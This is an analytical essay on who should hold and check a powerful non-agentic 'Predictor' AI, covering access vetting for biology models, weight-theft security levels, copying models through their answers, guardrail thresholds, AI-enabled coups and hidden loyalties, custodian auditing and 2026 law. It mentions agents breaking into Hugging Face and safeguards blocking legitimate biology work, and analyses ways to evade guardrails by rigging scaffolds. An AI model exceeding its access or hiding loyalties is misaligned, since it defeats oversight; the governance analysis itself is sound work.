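Biologists have faced tighter limits than security staff. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use the company's less capable Opus models for the time being, because Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions. Anthropic was then enrolling the first participants in a program, run with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special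 Access Program* says the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and employer and to describe a purpose that matches their institution's mission. Institutions must name someone responsible for handling insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI handles access to GPT-Rosalind, part of its most capable line for biology, separately. A purpose that matches the institution's mission is useful evidence, but requiring it favors established institutions, because an independent researcher with a good idea would have trouble supplying it.

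AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them, is close to a pure predictor. When Google DeepMind published it in May 2024, the company kept the code and weights private and offered a free website with a daily cap on predictions, a limited choice of molecules and a ban on commercial use. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest because they could not properly check the results or build on them. In November, DeepMind released the code and began giving the weights to academic researchers who applied.

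By then other groups had already released similar models, some with weights that anyone could download. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold to design drugs, so the restrictions may have been as much for business as for safety. They delayed wider access by about six months, and most of the burden fell on scientists with no harmful purpose.

### Guarding the weights

An interface can control access to a model only if nobody steals the model's weights. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published the standard analysis of this problem for RAND, an American research organization. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. According to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, these fall into nine categories, which include running unauthorized code, misusing existing login details, and attacks through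 physical access, suppliers and insiders.

The report also defines five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Developers do not publish their position on the RAND scale. In the FAR.AI talk *Security*, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate, and said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own machines. Companies tend to describe their security measures in their own terms. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 security standard since May 2025, according to a report by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. When Anthropic adopted the standard, it said this did not cover states that specifically targeted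 the company. OpenAI says it strengthened isolation and network controls around its training systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. These changes are welcome, but they can't be compared with a RAND level.

SecurityWeek reports RAND's view that current methods probably can't secure future models that have to interact with the internet. A predictor has an advantage because it doesn't need to browse or send files. The scaffold can fetch documents for it, and its answers are small. If it gave a million answers a day of a kilobyte each, the custodian could cap all outgoing data at 2 gigabytes a day, and copying a terabyte of weights would then take 500 days. An assistant that writes software all day would need a much higher cap. The cap doesn't stop somebody from carrying out a disk, so it has to be combined with physical security.

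Insiders are hard to guard against because their work requires access. If 200 people could each copy the weights and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft would be about 18%. If copying required two people to act together, at least two of the 200 would have to be willing, which has a chance of under 2%, and they would also have to find each other. Reducing the 200 to 20 would cut the chance of a theft from 18% to about 2%, even without the two-person rule. Custodians can do both, but operators who maintain the system and scientists who improve it will resist losing access.

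### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy a model without touching the weights, by training a new model on its answers. Calibrated probabilities make this easier. Say a certain kind of sky brings rain 70% of the time. Somebody who estimated that frequency by counting rainy days would need *n* such skies before the typical error fell to 5 percentage points:

0.7 × 0.3 / *n* = 0.05², so *n* = 84

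One query to a good predictor can give a rival the same figure as dozens of observations, so the rival saves the most where observations are most expensive.

Shevlane suggests quotas as a defense against copying a model through its answers. If a useful copy took 10 million answers and each account were limited to 1,000 questions a day, one account would need about 27 years, but 500 accounts would need 20 days. Quotas therefore depend on identity checks that stop one person from opening many accounts. The custodian could also round probabilities to the nearest 10%, which would reveal less about the model and make little difference to most users.

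A copy made this way is less dangerous than a stolen original, because the guardrail kept the most dangerous answers out of its training data. The copy might still infer some of those answers, as the museum's maintenance model could, and whoever made it would have no reason to add a guardrail.

### How long exclusivity lasts

Even if nobody steals or copies the model, others will build something similar. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about 4 months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, says that open models catch up "in only a few months".

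These estimates are for language models. The gap might be longer for a Predictor, because rivals would have to repeat its developers' work of sorting training data into facts and claims. AlphaFold 3 suggests that the gap need not be much longer when many groups want the same capability.

If a custodian vetted every user of a model for two years, rejected applicants could download one about as good after the first 4 to 7 months. For the remaining 17 to 20 months, the vetting would mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that users may respond to identity checks by moving to other services, where the custodian could not log their use.

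Restrictions still help where defenders can act within four months, which is enough time for many software fixes but not for vaccines. Each new model starts another four-month period, so a custodian can stay a few months ahead indefinitely, but the knowledge available to everyone keeps growing.

The lag also affects the Scientist AI guardrail, because its rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it. The earlier answer that raised a thief's chance of robbing a safe from 10% to 60% was a rise of 1.8 in log-probability, so a threshold of 1 would block it. If an open model would give the thief the same answer half the time anyway, his chance without the custodian's help would already be 35%. The rise would then be only about 0.5, and the scaffold would release the answer. The guardrail would thus loosen as open models improved, even with a perfectly honest Predictor. The custodians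 of several predictors could all follow the rule correctly and still loosen their guardrails together, because each expected the others to answer. Shevlane and Dafoe objected to this reasoning when researchers used it to defend risky publications. Designers could avoid the problem by calculating the baseline as if no comparable system existed, but the guardrail would then refuse some questions that anyone can get answered elsewhere.

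### Publishing the method

A custodian may keep a model's weights secret but still publish how it trained the model. Shevlane says developers also have to control training code and data, because anyone who has them can train a new version and change what it learns. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work on weights to techniques and design knowledge, and warns that unauthorized disclosure of these could, in some cases, lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, code and people's heads, and some can leak in a short conversation. RAND still considers the problem tractable and proposes five security levels for protecting methods.

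Publishing a method is therefore a partial release of the model. A group with a large computing center and good data might lack only the method, while a lone actor would still lack the computing power and data. Publication helps companies and states far more than individuals, so it adds less to the risk of novice bioterrorism than to the risk of surveillance or military use.

LawZero publishes its research, including the overview and the safety argument for Scientist AI. Its recruitment notices say that AI should be "cultivated as a global public good" that people develop and use safely. Neither the papers nor that statement commits it to releasing the weights of a trained Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues envisioned a public interface with restricted access.

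There is a good argument for publishing the design, since LawZero wants other developers to adopt it and outsiders need the details to find mistakes in its untested safety argument. The requirement that training never reward a forecast for its effects makes a rival's system safer and doesn't help attackers. Methods that make the Predictor more accurate for the same money are riskier to publish, because they help anyone who wants a strong predictor without a guardrail. So far LawZero has mostly published requirements, not an efficient recipe. Deciding what to publish will be harder if it has a recipe that works.

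### The case for openness

Open release has advantages for a system valued mainly for its honesty. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* argues that outsiders can't properly test, reproduce or challenge a model without its training data, even if its weights are open. Without that data, users would have to trust that nobody had chosen the Predictor's evidence or starting assumptions to favor a sponsor.

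People who run their own copy of a predictor also keep their questions private, and nobody else can switch it off. Access through a provider can be interrupted. In 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Mythos 5, and only a set of US organizations regained it after the US government lifted export controls. A similar interruption could disrupt a hospital that relied on a predictor for diagnosis. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models' data and code as well as their weights, says in *Who gets to understand AI* (2026) that open models reduce dependence on any one provider and make scientific tools cheaper to build.

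The remaining objection to controlled access is that whoever controls the interface decides who gets to know things. Shevlane accepts this worry but doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly. Publication lets everyone use a model as they like, without any say over how others use it, and it may help the powerful most. For example, an employee can't install AI surveillance software to watch the boss, even if the software is freely available. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This answer is convincing for surveillance but less so for medicine, where a laboratory in a poor country might gain a great deal from a free copy and would be a low priority for any company.

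Structured access can provide some of the benefits of openness. Outsiders could check a Predictor's calibration without its weights by sending it 10,000 questions whose answers they already know. Shevlane proposes that researchers upload their own inspection tools, which the developer runs on the model before returning the results. Both methods depend on the custodian running the tests honestly and on the same model it offers to users.

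A custodian could also publish some models and withhold others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common standard for when developers should release advanced models openly, and proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Among scientific predictors, the narrow and filtered models described earlier are the natural candidates for open release. A general Predictor with full knowledge of biology is the worst candidate, because someone could misuse a copy without modifying it.

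## Who should hold a powerful predictor and who should check them

Identity checks, quotas and secure storage protect a predictor from outsiders but not from its custodian, which already has the weights. The custodian's staff can query the model directly, without guardrails or quotas, and can choose not to keep a record. They need some of this freedom to test and repair the system, but some of them or their superiors could also misuse it.

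### An adviser who never objects

People who want to abuse power usually need help, and some of those they ask refuse, resign or call a journalist. Suppose a mayor wants to postpone an election she expects to lose, and needs 20 officials to work out which excuse the courts and the public would accept. If each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or telling a newspaper, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If a predictor could answer the questions she would have given to 15 of them, only five would have to know, and the chance would fall to about 23%. She could also ask the predictor which officials are least likely to refuse or talk. If she chose five who each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance would fall to about 5%.

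A commercial assistant might refuse to help her, but the Predictor would return accurate probabilities without alerting anyone. It can't sign the order or keep protesters out of the town hall, so she would still need people, or a scaffold that could act for her, to do those things.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyzes the larger version of this danger. It argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, above all soldiers and officials, and that advanced AI could remove this need. A leader might replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, someone might build a hidden loyalty into systems that a whole government relies on, or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

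The Scientist AI design helps against hidden loyalties. A conspirator could not train the Predictor to favor him without breaking the rules on how developers train it, so he would have to rig its data, its starting assumptions or the scaffold. The design helps much less against exclusive access. A group that alone could ask how judges, generals and voters would react to each of its plans would have a large advantage, whether or not the system had goals. Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, but this isn't an option for a Predictor that never refuses anything.

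Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument gives concentrated power as one example of harm. The "single actor" who ends up with the resources in that example may be a third party, but the system causes this by repeatedly underestimating harm.

The mayor could misuse the Predictor even if it made no errors. If the designers had put this harm on the list, an honest Predictor should estimate that answering her would make it more likely, and the guardrail should withhold the answers. But if she controls the scaffold, she can exempt her own office, or reword the harm so that it is already certain and no answer can raise its probability.

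### Who could misuse it and who could stop them

| Custodian | Who could misuse the predictor | Who could stop them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Executives and owners | Regulators, courts, staff | Pressure to earn money from it |
| State | Leaders and security agencies | Courts, parliament, voters | Leaders may control the people meant to check them |
| Nonprofit | Directors and senior staff | Its board, its funders, the state where it works | Dependence on a few funders |
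| International body | Its managers, or a group of member states | The other members | Deadlock, and the power of the host country |
| Several independent holders | Any one of them | The others, with similar models | More copies to guard |

A company has the most obvious conflict of interest of any potential holder. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, points out that an AI that can't act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. So a company that held a predictor would be tempted to turn it into an agent.

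He expects conflicts in governments too, which could use AI to dominate other countries or their opponents at home. He thinks it would be risky for even a democratic state to be the only one in control of the most advanced AI, because a political crisis could hand that control to whoever prevailed.

Good intentions don't settle who should hold a powerful predictor. In an interview reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), Bengio said that many leaders at the major AI companies share his concerns but believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. He called this "motivated cognition", meaning that people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image. A nonprofit with a moral mission could do the same, perhaps more easily, since it has no profits to make its staff suspicious of their own motives.

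Several institutions can each hold a copy of a predictor, or they can share control of one copy. Suppose there are five institutions, and each has an independent 2% chance of trying to abuse the predictor in a given year. If each has its own copy, the chance that at least one tries is about 10%, five times the risk with a single holder, but the others have equally good models with which to respond. If the five share one copy that runs only when any three agree, the chance that at least three try to abuse it in the same year is about 1 in 13,000. But shared control also lets three members block the other two from useful work, and it leaves a single copy that one government could seize.

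The assumption of independence in this example is generous, because five institutions in allied countries might all give way to the same pressure during a war. Whether the other four could respond also depends on the kind of abuse. They could expose a propaganda campaign or repair the software flaws that a rogue holder was exploiting, but their predictors would help little against the first release of a biological weapon.

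### Bengio's network and the joint laboratory

In a 2023 article, Bengio proposed separate copies of a predictor, or something close to that. A network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies would develop safe AI to defend against rogue AI systems. Governments would provide most of the money but not run the laboratories. An umbrella organization would pool some funding and computing power and set common standards, and the rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance.

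He gives several reasons for having many laboratories. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would still have AI of comparable power. Researchers also make faster progress when groups try different approaches and share results. He compares dictators to learning systems that consider only one interpretation of the data, and democracies to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs all the plausible ones.

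His proposal would concentrate power in whoever runs the few laboratories allowed to work on the most dangerous systems. He partly acknowledges this problem, which is why he puts so much weight on the laboratories' governance. He also wants them to keep their defensive methods and capability advances secret so that attackers can't study them. That secrecy would make it harder for the public to check them, and outside inspectors would need permission to see what the laboratories keep secret. LawZero has so far taken a different course by publishing its main safety argument.

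Others have proposed a single joint laboratory, often modeled on CERN, the particle physics center near Geneva. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, goes furthest, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban the work everywhere else. CERN offers some useful precedents. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, and the founding treaty rules out military work. The treaty also requires CERN to make its results public, which a laboratory holding a dangerous predictor could do only in part.

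If only one body could legally hold a powerful predictor, that body would be a single point of failure, which Bengio's network is meant to avoid. This arrangement would also require the United States and China to give up work that both consider vital. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for one global institution had already faded because the challenges and actors were too varied and the geopolitics too complicated. Many people instead expected overlapping institutions with narrower tasks.

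Bengio still prefers cooperation between countries. He told the Public Policy Forum (2026) that LawZero had been negotiating with other governments because the most ethical way to develop AI is for several countries to do it together as a global public good.

### LawZero's own arrangements

LawZero will probably be the first to hold a Predictor built to its design, so its governance is a practical test of these ideas. Bengio told Goldman that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". He said LawZero would face difficult decisions about whom to work with, how to share its research and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". In January 2026 LawZero appointed a board and a global advisory council to help with these decisions.

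LawZero's board has six members, according to its *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand, joins* (2026). The chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The others are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former California Supreme Court justice; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce; Valérie Pisano, who runs the Mila research institute; and Bengio. Ardern and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, sit on the council, whose members are unpaid.

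These are people with reputations to protect, and few of them need anything from LawZero. Two of the six are close to the project, since Bengio leads the research and founded Mila, where LawZero began. The other four could presumably outvote them, but only if they knew something was wrong. LawZero gives the group the job of safeguarding its mission, and its priorities for the first year were fundraising, computing power and a larger global presence. It did not announce rules on who inside the organization may query a trained Predictor, or who would audit them. This is understandable while there is no Predictor to query, but such rules will be much harder to impose on a team used to working without them.

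LawZero also depends on government money. It chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, BetaKit reports, but the C$300 million that Canada and Germany committed in September is several times what its first philanthropic backers gave. The Canadian AI minister said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". LawZero's new computing infrastructure will also be in Canada, so in an emergency the Canadian government could take control of the machines, but the German government could not. Having two government funders is better than having one, because either can publicly criticize the other. But it still falls short of the multilateral arrangement that Bengio thought in 2023 was necessary for government funding.

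### Separating those who ask from those who set the limits

A predictor's custodian could have one group ask it questions and another set the guardrail's thresholds and list of harms. Most companies separate duties in the same way, so that the person who orders goods can't also approve the payment.

The 2026 safety argument uses a limit on total added risk, A_safe, to decide which Predictors count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that lowering this limit usually makes more Predictors count as dangerous and may weaken the theorem's guarantee. A developer who wants to certify its system therefore has an incentive to set the limit high. The paper leaves the choice to "the designer", but it would be safer to give it to someone who gains nothing from the certificate.

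Another check is to require approval from several people. At 10,000 queries a day and five minutes each, reviewing every query would take more than 800 hours daily. Reviewers could instead approve classes of query, such as the side effects of a group of heart drugs. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve 20% of bad requests and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, independently of the others. Requiring all three to approve would let through 0.8% of bad requests and reject about 27% of good ones.

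| Rule | Bad requests that pass | Good requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 10% | 3% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27% |

A custodian might require all three reviewers to approve questions about viruses or elections, and two to approve everything else. The figures apply only if the reviewers judge independently. They won't if all three report to the same director, so at least one should come from outside.

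Misuse can also hide within an approved class of queries. The mayor could get approval for research on court backlogs and then ask mostly about which judges are too busy to hear an urgent case. Someone has to read the log to catch this. If a project takes 30 queries out of 100,000, an auditor who reads a random 1% of the log has only about a 26% chance of seeing any of them. Reading 10% raises the chance to about 96%, but the auditor would probably learn nothing from a single innocent-looking question about judges. Auditors would do better to sort the log by person and purpose and read whole projects.

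Whoever checks the custodian also has to know that the query log is complete. They could compare it with the machines' running time. If the computers ran for 100 hours and the logged queries account for 60, someone has to explain the other 40. This comparison would miss a second copy of the predictor running on other machines, so the custodian's safeguards against theft have to apply to its own directors, who may be the only people able to order an exception.

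An outside auditor could use an honest predictor to check its custodian, even though the predictor won't report misuse on its own. The auditor could give it a project's queries and ask how likely it is that they serve a plan to postpone an election. A human employee might lie out of loyalty or fear, but the Predictor should answer the auditor as accurately as it answered the mayor. The auditor would need direct access to the Predictor, through a scaffold that the custodian hasn't altered, and the custodian would have to let the auditor act on the result.

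A custodian could publish its list of harms, the classes of question it refuses, and every exemption for its own staff or for a government, so that people outside the institution have something to check. If it later dropped concentration of power from the list, journalists and members of parliament could ask why. It might share the exact thresholds only with auditors, since a malicious user who knew them could plan questions to stay just below them.

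The remaining check is the company's own staff. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, reports that Bengio wrote an open letter in late 2026 asking people at the leading AI companies to consider leaving. Resignations can slow a company down and warn the public, but people who leave can no longer see what happens inside.

Security measures can weaken this check as well. Cutting access from 200 people to 20 makes theft of the weights much less likely but leaves fewer witnesses to abuse. If each person who could see an abuse had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. A custodian could keep both benefits by letting many people read the log but only a few access the weights.

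### What the law requires as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its inputs how to generate "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (quoted by Gardhouse and colleagues). The definition also requires "explicit or implicit objectives". It would seem weak for a custodian to argue that the Predictor has none, because the same would be true of most forecasting software, which the word "predictions" plainly includes.

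Most of the duties in the EU's AI law apply only to high-risk systems, which include systems meant for use in eight areas, such as education and the courts, and safety components of certain products. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A predictor for general scientific research would probably not be high-risk anyway.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and summarize the training data, and those with the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. These rules may not cover a pure predictor. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A Predictor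 that returns only numbers would not meet the second condition, although the Explainer, which writes out reasons, would. The guidelines also list models of the weather or of physical systems as examples that are not general-purpose. A broad Predictor should still count under the Act's own test, which is whether a model can competently do a wide range of tasks, but a developer could dispute this.

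Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents poorly because it assumes that people stand between an AI system and its effects. A predictor fits that assumption, but when a predictor is misused, the person in between is the danger. The Act mainly regulates those who put a system or model on the market or into use, and it exempts models that serve only scientific research and uses that serve only national security. A custodian that kept a predictor to itself might therefore have few obligations under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments have the money and expertise to enforce the rules that do apply.

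California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to regulating the custodian's own use. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year, far more than LawZero earns. These developers have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, which would cover a predictor's answers, but it doesn't include seizing political power.

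New York's RAISE Act will put similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 and require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois employment law, in force since January 2026, regulates decisions instead of models. Employers must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring or promotion. The law's definition of AI includes systems that produce predictions, so it applies to a pure predictor regardless of whether the system counts as an agent or a general model.

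National governments have mostly made promises. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Those are sensible checks on a custodian, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It also covers only the companies, so it doesn't limit what a government could do with its own predictor. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel might help if an agent escaped, but a state that quietly used a predictor against its own citizens would have no incident to report.

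Other countries may press for more oversight. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who write that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members admit AI companies to their markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. This could work well against a company that sells answers from a predictor. But a government or nonprofit that sells nothing has no market access to lose, so an auditor could get in only if the host country's law or a condition of the custodian's funding required it.
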